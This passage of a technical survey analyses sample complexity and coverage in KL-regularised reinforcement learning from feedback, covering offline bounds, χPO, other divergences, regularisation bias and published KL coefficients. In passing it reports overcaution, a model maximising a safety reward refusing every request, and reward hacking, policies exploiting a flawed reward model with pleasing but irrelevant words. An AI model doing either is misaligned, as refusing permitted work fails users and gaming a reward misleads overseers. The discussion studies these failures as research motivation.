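The D² in the two-stage algorithm's burn-in measures all-policy coverage, which has to account for every possible response, a harsh requirement for text. Suppose a reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time and produces a certain string of repeated tokens once in a billion answers. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D² is at least a billion, even though the optimal policy $\pi^*$ almost never produces that string. Single-policy coverage counts only the responses that $\pi^*$ gives.

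Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved the first 1/ε bound for purely offline learning that needs only single-policy coverage. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, fits a reward to n ratings of responses from the reference policy. It then subtracts a penalty from each estimate, proportional to √(log N/n)·D(x, y), where D²(x, y) is the data coverage of that particular response. Finally, it returns the optimal policy for the lowered reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small enough ε, it needs on the order of

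$$\frac{D_*^2\log N}{\beta\,\epsilon},\qquad D_*^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[D^2(x,y)\big]$$

ratings. As before, the loss is at most 1/β times the squared reward error under some policy between $\pi^*$ and the learned one. When every error is an underestimate, moving from the true reward to the lowered one takes probability away from the most underestimated responses, which are also the ones with the largest squared errors. The average squared error is therefore largest at $\pi^*$, and only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters.

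Their lower bound shows that some coverage factor is unavoidable with a fixed dataset. For any β below about 0.36 and any C between 2 and $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, there is a problem with coverage at most C on which every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$C\log N\cdot\min\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon},\ \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big)$$

ratings, for small enough ε. A response that the reference policy gives with probability 1/C receives only n/C of the ratings, so its squared reward error is about C/n. If the optimal policy gives that response often, the loss is about C/(βn).

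The allowed values of C go up to 12 at β = 0.1 and about 270,000 at β = 0.02. In the worst case, then, the number of ratings an offline learner needs grows exponentially in 1/β, and a better proof cannot remove this factor. KL-UCB avoids it because an online learner can request the ratings it lacks.

### Where the two coverage measures disagree

The upper bound contains $D_*^2$ and the lower bound contains C. For a plain list of responses to one prompt, $D_*^2$ is the sum of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the responses, so $D_*^2$ is at most the number of responses times C. With several prompts, this limit is also multiplied by the number of prompts.

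When responses share features, neither measure bounds the other. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The reward is the sum of the two features, so the third response is best. At β = 0.1, the reference policy gives the third response once in 22,027 draws, while the optimal policy gives it half the time, so the density ratio is about 11,000. But $D_*^2$ is only about 3, because the third response's reward is the sum of the other two rewards and the learner can work it out without seeing that response. In their opposite example, every good response is rare and has its own feature. $D_*^2$ is then of order d·C for d features, because learning about one response doesn't help with another.

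*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* closed the gap in the tabular case by giving each response its own penalty. For S prompts with A responses each, the general bound gives S²A²C/(βε), which is too large by a factor of SA. With 1,000 prompts and 10 responses each, that factor is 10,000. The gap remains open for general reward classes.

### When the exponential worst case is loose

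The density ratio can reach $e^{B/\beta}$ only if good responses are extremely rare under the reference policy. Consider a task where an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and suppose that a fraction p of the reference policy's answers are correct. The normalising constant is then $1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$, so every correct answer has the ratio

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}=\frac{1}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}}<\frac{1}{p}.$$

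The limit is 1/p because probabilities sum to one. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, the optimal policy can make correct answers at most ten times as common.

| β | $e^{1/\beta}$ | Ratio at p = 0.1 | Ratio at p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 10.0 | 21,600 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 10.0 | 998,000 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |

The lemma overstates the ratio by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰ at p = 0.1 and β = 0.02, but it is nearly exact at p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1. As β decreases, the ratio grows exponentially in 1/β until around β = 1/log(1/p), which is 0.43 for p = 0.1 and 0.07 for p = 10⁻⁶, and then levels off to a constant. Below that point, lowering β no longer worsens coverage, though 1/β still grows.

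A ratio of a million is still a serious problem for an offline learner. With β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, C/(βε) is 50,000 at p = 0.1 and 5 billion at p = 10⁻⁶, leaving out constants and log N. At p = 10⁻⁶, a million rated answers would contain one correct answer on average. A learner could do better only if the reward model generalised from incorrect answers to correct ones.

The KL penalty helps to keep the ratio at 1/p. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* points out that, even as β approaches zero, the regularised optimum spreads its probability over all the best responses in proportion to the reference policy. If 300 of 1,000 responses that are equally likely under the reference policy are best, the ratio tends to 3.3. An unregularised learner that settles on one of the 300 has a ratio of 1,000.

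For graded rewards, the share of reference responses whose reward is within β of the best takes the place of p. Those responses contribute at least that share times $e^{r_{\max}/\beta-1}$ to the normalising constant, where $r_{\max}$ is the best reward, so C is at most e divided by the share. The share usually shrinks as β decreases. If the rewards of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is almost exactly 1/β, or 50 at β = 0.02. A bound of C/(βε) then grows as 1/β².

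C is also a maximum over prompts, so one hard prompt can determine it. Suppose p is 0.1 on 999 prompts and 10⁻⁶ on one. At small β, C is a million, while the average of 1/p over prompts is about 1,010. An average such as $D_*^2$ is less sensitive to one hard prompt, but for plain lists it adds up the ratios of all correct answers. With a million differently worded correct answers and p = 0.1, the sum is 10 million. For text, the reward model therefore needs to treat similar answers alike.

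### What linear reward models require of the reference policy

If the reward is a weighted sum of d features φ(x, y), the data coverage of a response has a formula:

$$D^2(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x,y),$$

where Σ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over prompts and reference responses. The formula compares the size of the response's features in each direction with how much the reference data varies in that direction. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, D²(x, y) is exactly d. Since $\pi^*$ makes no response more than C times as likely, $D_*^2$ is at most C·d. It stays near d if the optimal policy combines features in roughly the same proportions as the reference policy does.

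A real reference model would have to satisfy this for every feature that good answers rely on. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 features, one of which marks a valid proof. Suppose also that this feature appears in every optimal answer but only one reference answer in 10,000, and is nearly uncorrelated with the other features. It then adds about 10,000 to $D_*^2$, ten times as much as the other features together would add under perfect coverage. It adds much less if the other features predict whether a proof is valid.

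Developers could estimate this quantity by taking the features from the last hidden layer of a reward model, estimating Σ from the reference policy's answers, and averaging the formula over answers from a trained policy that stands in for $\pi^*$. An average of a few times d would be reassuring, but only if the reward model's earlier layers stay fixed. If training changes those layers, the features change too, and Zhao and colleagues point only to heuristic approximations of D² for neural networks in general.

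### Coverage as a limit on computation

Poor coverage increases the number of human labels needed in offline learning. When the learner can choose which responses to have labeled, poor coverage increases the computation needed instead. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and draws from the model separately. They study policies that reweight the reference policy by the exponential of a linear function of d features, where the learner discovers a response's features only by drawing it.

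With rewards between 0 and 1 and at least 1/β³ features, they prove that any algorithm must either rate at least an eighth of all possible responses or make at least on the order of

$$\min\!\big(C,\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\big)$$

draws. Their hard problem has one good response that the reference policy rarely gives. A learner can draw from the reference policy about C times until the response appears. It can also try policies with other weights, but these are unlikely to produce the response unless their weights point almost exactly the right way, and finding that direction by trial and error takes exponentially many attempts in d.

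Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of ratings independent of C. It first draws many pairs of answers from the reference policy and requests ratings only when the difference between a pair's features is unlike anything it has already had rated. Most pairs add nothing new, so the number of ratings stays limited however many pairs it draws. It then alternates between fitting the reward and collecting ratings from a policy that ignores the estimated reward wherever the first stage left it uncertain. Ignoring those estimates keeps the policy close enough to the reference for rejection sampling to take about C draws per answer. For a reward range of 1, the totals are of order

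$$\frac{d^2}{\beta\,\min\{\epsilon,\beta\}}\ \text{ratings}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C}{\beta^2}\,(\text{number of ratings})^2\ \text{draws},$$

up to logarithms. The number of ratings grows at the fast rate when ε is below β, and never falls below d²/β² for larger ε.

For a task with p = 10⁻⁶, this is a large improvement in principle. Finding a correct answer takes about a million draws, which are easier for a developer to buy than billions of labels. But the proven bound on the number of draws is far larger than C. With 10 features, C = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 100,000 ratings and 10 trillion draws. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could reduce this.

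They also show that changing the training loss isn't enough. Assuming a standard conjecture about hard computational problems, no algorithm that collects data only from policies of this linear form can be efficient in both ratings and running time, even if the running time is allowed to grow exponentially in 1/β. This rules out an efficient implementation of XPO for these policies. The result doesn't apply to SpannerSampling, which filters and reweights answers as it generates them.

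Exploring token by token can reduce the computation further. If the optimal policy at most doubles the probability of each token, the ratio for a 200-token answer can reach 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. By the density-ratio lemma, this can happen only when B/β is at least 139. A second algorithm replaces C with the largest ratio for a single token, which is 2 in this example. It requires the optimal policy to have a linear form at every token, which a linear reward for whole answers doesn't guarantee. Foster and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

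### Whether a KL penalty controls coverage

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference on average, but it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses only lightly. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 1%, scaling the others down slightly. The KL divergence is only 0.08. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.008, which is less than the apparent gain of 0.01 in expected reward if the reward model overrates that response by 1.

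Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty should instead use the χ²-divergence, which depends on the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. The square root of that average bounds the ratio of the average reward error under the policy to the root-mean-square error on the reference data. In the example the average is 101, so the error could be ten times as large under the policy, a risk that the KL divergence barely reflects.

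Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z, where z = $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with z + log z, which corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The optimal policy can then raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + B/β, instead of $e^{B/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 and B = 1, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,026.

In an example based on one in the paper, the learner has 1,000 comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy. A safe response has reward 0.5 and probability 1/2 under the reference policy. Two rare responses have probability 1/2000 each. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The remaining responses have reward 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which one is better. If it does, DPO at β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response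 96% of the probability, while χPO at the same β gives it about 0.5%.

Raising β to 0.15 largely avoids DPO's failure in this example, cutting the bad response's share to 2.6% and leaving 94% for the safe one. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in reward against any chosen policy is at most of order

$$B\,e^{2B}\sqrt{\frac{C_1\log(M/p)}{n}},$$

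where $C_1$ is the chosen policy's average ratio to the reference, M is the number of candidate policies and p is here the allowed probability of failure. This is single-policy coverage, but at the slow rate, since the guarantee concerns reward without any penalty. The factor $e^{2B}$ comes from comparisons, and solving for n turns it into $e^{4B}$. For B = 4.6 that is about 96 million, so controlling coverage doesn't rescue the bound when comparisons are lopsided.

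This is consistent with KL-PCB's fast rate, because KL-PCB subtracts an explicit penalty for uncertainty and doesn't depend on the KL term for caution. For large models, though, making χPO's one-line change is far easier than computing D(x, y) for every response.

### What other divergences change

Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence can remove the coverage factor from the fast rate. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the reference policy, and the KL and χ² divergences are both examples. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the second derivative of f is at least α everywhere, plain least squares without pessimism needs on the order of log N/(αβε) ratings, and they give a matching lower bound.

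The second derivative of f controls how strongly the penalty resists a further shift in probability. If it stays above α, a reward error on a response can shift the policy only in proportion to that response's reference probability. The loss is then at most the mean squared error on the reference data divided by αβ, and the data controls that error directly. For the KL divergence, f is x log x and the second derivative is 1/x, so at a ratio of 1,000 the resistance is a thousandth of its value at the reference policy. Substituting α = 1/C into the formula gives C·log N/(βε), which grows in the same way as the lower bound for KL.

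Zhao and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. They used 20 features, 100 responses and three reference policies of different quality. As the data grew, the losses for the three policies stayed apart under KL regularisation but nearly coincided under χ² regularisation. An experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, was less clear. The gap under KL was considerable at first but vanished with more data, whereas a constant coverage factor should have kept the losses apart by a constant ratio.

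The price of a stronger penalty is a different optimum. In the 0/1 task with p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the three penalties give:

| Penalty | Second derivative of f | Ratio for a correct answer | Share of correct answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 1 | 11 | 0.0011% |
| KL | 1/x | 21,600 | 2.2% |
| Forward KL | 1/x² | 900,000 | 90% |

The χ² bound doesn't require coverage because its optimal policy rarely produces responses that are missing from the data. The reference policy is already within 0.000005 of optimal on the χ² objective, so any realistic guarantee is trivial. When p = 0.1, by contrast, the χ² optimum at β = 0.1 gives only correct answers, so the stronger penalty doesn't reduce reward.

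Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, mainly penalises the policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* derives the optimal policy under this penalty, $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, where λ is slightly larger than the best reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Although this formula contains no exponential, the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference can exceed $e^{B/\beta}$, because the policy can move most of its probability to one very rare response as long as it leaves a little for everything else.

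The fast rates proven for forward KL therefore have larger coverage factors. They are $C\,D_*^2\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$ for general reward classes and $C^2SA/(\beta\epsilon)$ for plain lists. The lower bound for lists, $SA/(\beta\epsilon)$, has no coverage factor, so it is unknown how much of the $C^2$ is necessary.

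## Translating a regularised guarantee into a guarantee about reward

Fast-rate theorems bound the gap in reward minus penalty, but many users judge a model by reward or task success alone. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, a learner that uses the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in every round has no regularised regret, but it loses 0.01 in reward per round, or about 10,000 over a million rounds. A standard bandit algorithm with no penalty would lose on the order of √(3 × 10⁶), or about 1,700. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret might not achieve optimal ordinary regret.

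The learned policy's shortfall in reward has two parts. The regularised optimum may earn less than the best response, and no amount of data removes this regularisation bias. The learned policy may also earn less than the regularised optimum.

### The regularisation bias

Take one prompt, whose best response $y^*$ has reward $r_{\max}$. The optimal value of the objective is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Every term in that average is positive, so keeping only the term for $y^*$ gives a lower bound:

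$$J(\pi^*)\ \ge\ \beta\log\!\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta}\big)\ =\ r_{\max}-\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)}.$$

The KL penalty is never negative, so the expected reward of $\pi^*$ is at least $J(\pi^*)$. The bias is therefore at most β·log(1/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)$). In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. The actual bias is 0.01, and the KL penalty that $\pi^*$ incurs accounts for nearly all of the difference.

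For text, the limit is usually too large to be useful, because any particular long answer is improbable. If the reference policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 50%, the whole answer has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. At β = 0.02, the limit is 2.8, which is nearly three times the full range of the reward if that range is 1. But thousands of differently worded answers may be just as good, and the derivation uses the probability of only one.

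### Comparing with the top fraction of reference responses

A milder comparison takes those other answers into account. Since $\pi^*$ maximises the objective, its value is at least that of any other policy q:

$$J(\pi^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Let q draw from the reference policy but keep only the top fraction p of responses, ranked by true reward. This makes each of those responses 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/p). The expected reward of $\pi^*$ is therefore at least the average reward of the top fraction, minus β·log(1/p).

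| β | Cost against the top 10% | Top thousandth | Top millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.691 | 1.382 |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.345 | 0.691 |
| 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.138 | 0.276 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

With a reward range of 1, a shortfall of at most 0.138 at β = 0.02 is a meaningful guarantee because the comparison is with the top thousandth of reference answers. Their average reward is at least as high as the average reward from keeping the best of 1,000 draws. If one reference answer in 1,000 solves a problem, $\pi^*$ solves it at least 86% of the time.

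The inequality holds for every p, so we can choose the p that gives the tightest bound. If reference rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best choice at β = 0.02 is p = 0.04, which guarantees that $\pi^*$ is within 0.084 of the maximum reward. The true gap is about 0.02, so the bound is roughly four times too large.

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) uses the same step in a proof, with a policy that is uniform over a small region near the best response. Shrinking the region raises the policy's average reward but also its KL divergence. Balancing the two gives an upper bound on the bias that scales as the coefficient to the power 1 − 1/γ, where γ is a parameter of the reward class. When γ = 2, halving the bound requires dividing the coefficient by four.

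A learned policy with suboptimality ε satisfies the same inequality with ε subtracted. At β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, its reward is at most 0.148 below the top thousandth's average. Foster and colleagues, who treat β as fixed though possibly small, describe a bound on regularised suboptimality as ensuring near-optimal reward without much drift from the reference policy. The inequality quantifies "near-optimal". More data can shrink the 0.01 but not the remaining 0.138, which comes from β.

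### Why removing the bias restores the slow rate

Lowering β until the bias is acceptable brings back the slow rate, as it did for the entropy bonus in the first section. Suppose a user wants a total shortfall of at most α against the top fraction p, and allows half for bias and half for learning error. Then β·log(1/p) = α/2 and ε = α/2, so ε = β·log(1/p). When p is below about 37%, ε is larger than β, which puts the target accuracy on the slow side of the crossover.

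For α = 0.1 and p = 1/1000, ε is 0.05 and β is 0.0072. Up to constants, the fast-rate formula 1/(βε) gives about 2,800 samples, while the slow-rate formula 1/ε² gives 400.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument for problems with several steps. With H effective steps, |A| actions and a uniform reference policy, the regularised optimum is within βH·log|A| of the unregularised one. Regularising only to approximate the unregularised optimum to accuracy ε therefore requires β of about ε/(H·log|A|). With 40 steps and ten actions, β is about ε/92. At that β, the paper's sample complexity returns to the slow rate of KH³/ε², where K is the number of state–action pairs.

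This agrees with existing lower bounds for unregularised reward, which are also of order KH³/ε². Those bounds cover every algorithm, including ones that use a KL penalty during training, so a 1/ε guarantee for reward against the best policy requires an extra assumption about the problem, such as a clear gap between good and bad responses.

Regularisation can still help when only reward matters. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm that repeatedly updates its value estimates from simulated transitions. Its KL penalty measures distance from the algorithm's own previous policy instead of a fixed reference. The penalty makes each new policy depend on a weighted sum of past estimates, so their sampling errors partly cancel. The algorithm needs about KH³/ε² transitions for ε up to 1/√H, which matches the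 lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The penalty helps a simple algorithm reach the slow-rate limit but doesn't improve the 1/ε² dependence.

Huang and colleagues find the same trade-off for their χ² penalty. If s² is the mean squared error of the fitted reward and $C_1$ is the comparison policy's average ratio to the reference, their bound on the shortfall in reward includes a bias of $\beta C_1$ and an overoptimisation error of $s^2/\beta$. With $C_1$ = 10 and s² = 0.0001, these two terms add up to:

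| β | Bias | Overoptimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.205 |
| 0.0032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 |

The total is smallest when the terms are equal, where it is $2s\sqrt{C_1}$. Since s² falls as 1/n with n samples, this minimum falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which explains the slow rate of χPO.

### How far the learned policy's reward can be from the optimum's

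A user might accept the bias and ask only whether the learned policy $\hat\pi$ earns as much reward as $\pi^*$. The KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^*$ is ε/β, and Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies can give to any set of responses. The distance is at most √(KL/2), and expected rewards can differ by at most B times the distance, so

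$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\big|\ \le\ B\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2\beta}}.$$

At β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, this limit is half the reward range. To keep the difference to at most α, ε can be at most 2βα²/B². Substituting that value into 1/(βε) gives B²/(2β²α²) samples, which is the slow rate in α with an additional factor of 1/β². With B = 1 and β = 0.02, this is 1,250 times the usual 1/α².

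The square root isn't just an artefact of the inequality. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. A learner that underestimates the gap gets:

| Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Loss in the objective | Loss in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 71.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
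| 0.099 | 72.9% | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |

Making the estimate ten times more accurate cuts the loss in the objective a hundredfold but the loss in reward only tenfold. The objective is flat near $\pi^*$, so an almost equal reduction in the penalty offsets a small loss in reward. If the learner overestimates the gap instead, it gets more reward than $\pi^*$ but also a larger penalty. In the first row, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss in reward to 0.0023, just above the actual loss.

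#### Comparing policies at the same KL divergence

If $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the penalties cancel and the shortfall in reward is exactly ε. No policy within that divergence of the reference earns more reward than $\pi^*$, so the fast rate suits a user who sets a KL budget and wants the most reward within it. However, the theorems fix β, and the β that corresponds to a given budget depends on the unknown reward.

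In practice, the KL budget may matter more than the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence.

#### Tasks with clearly right and wrong answers

Pinsker's inequality can be far too pessimistic when good and bad responses have very different rewards. Return to the task where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 10% of reference answers are correct. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy almost never answers wrongly. The largest drop in accuracy that a given ε allows is:

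| Suboptimality ε | Pinsker's limit | Largest actual drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.00013 |

The drop is nearly proportional to ε, so the fast rate carries over to accuracy here. This is consistent with the lower bounds for unregularised reward, because the hard problems used to prove them have options whose values differ by only about ε, whereas these answers differ by the whole reward range. A regularised guarantee can therefore be a good guide to success on a task with an automatic checker, but it may be much less informative for graded judgements of quality, where many answers have similar rewards.

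### When the regularised objective is the goal

The calculations so far treat the penalty as a source of error, but Xiong and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone is the wrong goal for a generative model. The policy with the highest reward is typically deterministic, whereas a useful model should give varied answers that stay faithful to its training data. They add that a model maximising a "safety reward" tends to refuse every request. A flawed reward model makes the problem worse, since the policy may learn to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns against maximising an evaluator's confidence without limit, because the result could be adversarial.

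*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this position a formal basis. It treats the reference policy as a prior over responses and the reward as evidence, so the regularised optimum $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this view, $\pi^*$ is the target, and the regularisation bias isn't an error.

Small coefficients still require many samples for a user who accepts this view. The natural measure of accuracy is now the KL divergence from the posterior, k = ε/β. Substituting ε = βk into 1/(βε) gives 1/(β²k), which is a fast rate in k but grows with the square of 1/β. For k = 0.1, this gives 1,000 samples at β = 0.1 and 25,000 at β = 0.02, before factors for coverage and the reward class.

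#### What the Bayesian view assumes about β

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood measures how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over another, so β has to reflect how much evidence the reward provides. Suppose labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, or at odds of 2.7 to 1. If the reward is in Bradley–Terry units, β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2.7, while β = 0.1 multiplies them by 22,026, as if ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength had all favoured it.

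A developer who selects β by comparing finished models is using the regularised objective to get a model that does well on some other measure, rather than setting β to match an estimate of the strength of the evidence. The developer therefore needs a guarantee about that other measure.

#### The penalty as insurance against reward-model errors

Another defence of the objective relies on the reward model being wrong in places. Let $\hat r$ be its score, r the true reward and h the absolute difference between them. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove an inequality that limits a policy's average error h in terms of its KL divergence from the reference policy. Choosing 1/β for the free parameter in their inequality and rearranging gives

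$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{h/\beta}\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the regularised objective with the reward model's scores maximises a lower bound on true reward. This is a strong argument for the objective, but the bound is useful only if the last term is small. Suppose the reward model is exact except that it overrates one reference response in a million by 1. The last term is then 0.002 at β = 0.1, 0.31 at β = 0.05 and 0.72 at β = 0.02. In this example, the bound is useful when β is well above 1/log(10⁶), or about 0.07, but not when β is well below it.

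This defence is also hard to reconcile with the fast-rate theorems, which assume realisability. Under that assumption, the reward estimate becomes accurate with enough data, so the penalty is no longer needed to protect against its errors. If the penalty is justified by errors that more data won't remove, the assumption fails and the theorems don't apply as stated. Using the penalty to keep answers varied and faithful doesn't raise this problem, because that reason holds even when the reward model is exact.

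### The objection that the penalty leaves the reward unrepaired

Wang, Liu and Blanchet use the inequality to decide how far to distrust the reward model, and they argue against relying on the KL penalty. In their view, the penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, but it "does not repair the proxy itself", so training still maximises a flawed reward, only over a smaller set of policies.

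*GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, illustrates the objection with two outputs that the reference policy produces equally often, so only the proxy reward distinguishes them. If the reward model scores the worse output higher by 0.1, the optimal policy for that reward model produces it 2.7 times as often as the better one at β = 0.1, and 148 times as often at β = 0.02. The ratio shrinks as β grows, but the worse output always remains more likely.

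*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, because it keeps the policy near its starting point. The paper instead penalises large policy gradients to steer training towards regions where the reward model is accurate.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet correct the reward signal by looking for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all reward functions within an allowed distance of the reward model's scores. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward of sampled answers, and the allowed distance grows as the policy moves away from the reference. They tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the judge. The judge's score for the model rose by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO,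 two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

The explicit KL coefficient was zero in every run of that experiment. The results suggest that correcting the reward improves on training without a penalty, but the experiment didn't compare the correction with a well-tuned KL penalty.

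## Putting production KL coefficients on the scale of the theory

Published KL coefficients range from 0 to 5, but they can't be compared directly because developers use rewards of different sizes, rescale them in different ways, and sometimes divide the coefficient by the length of the answer. The theory depends on the scaled reward range B/β. After conversion to this scale, the main published runs that use a KL penalty have a B/β between roughly 30 and 3,300.

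### What developers report

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a KL coefficient of 0.02 for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a reward model trained on human rankings. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 0.01 for Meta's two smaller chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 in their original DPO experiments, except for summarisation, where they used 0.5.

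For tasks such as mathematics, many developers have since replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports coefficients of 0.05 and 0.07 for this training, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports values from 0.03 to 0.1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for its reasoning model, which was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) reports the same value. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a much larger coefficient, 5, for a version of DPO that averages over the tokens of each answer.

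Coefficients in research experiments from 2026 vary just as much. The KL coefficient for GRPO is 0.02 in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), 0.01 in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and 0.001 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). *GraphCert* (2026) lists an initial value of 0.0001. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) use no KL term.

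| Model or study | Year | Method | β | Reward | Rescaling | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | PPO | 0.02 | Learned, range not given | Shifted to a mean of 0 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts; 256,000 rollouts |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | PPO | 0.01 and 0.005 | Learned | Divided by standard deviation | About 2.9 million comparisons; 100,000–200,000 rollouts |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | DPO | 0.1 and 0.5 | Implied by the policy | None | 170,000 dialogue pairs |
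| Tülu 3 | 2024 | PPO | 0.05 (8B), 0.07 (70B) | Verifier: 10 or 0, and −10 if unfinished | Applied after subtracting the penalty | 100,000 rollouts |
| OLMo 2 | 2025 | PPO | 0.05 (7B), 0.1 and 0.03 (13B) | Verifier | Not given | Not given |
| OLMo 2 | 2025 | GRPO | 0.1 (32B) | Verifier | By group | 16 answers per prompt |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | GRPO | 0.001 | Accuracy plus format rules | By group | 5.3 million rollouts |
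| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | Implied by the policy | Divided by answer length | 150,000–260,000 pairs |
| *From Lossy to Verified* | 2026 | GRPO | 0.02 | 1 if correct, −1.5 if wrong, plus smaller costs | By group | 8 answers per prompt |
| *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* | 2026 | GRPO | None | Verifier: 1 or 0 | By group | About 2 million rollouts |

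A rollout is one answer that the model generates during training. An automatically scored rollout costs far less than a human label, so the rollout counts and label counts in the last column aren't interchangeable.

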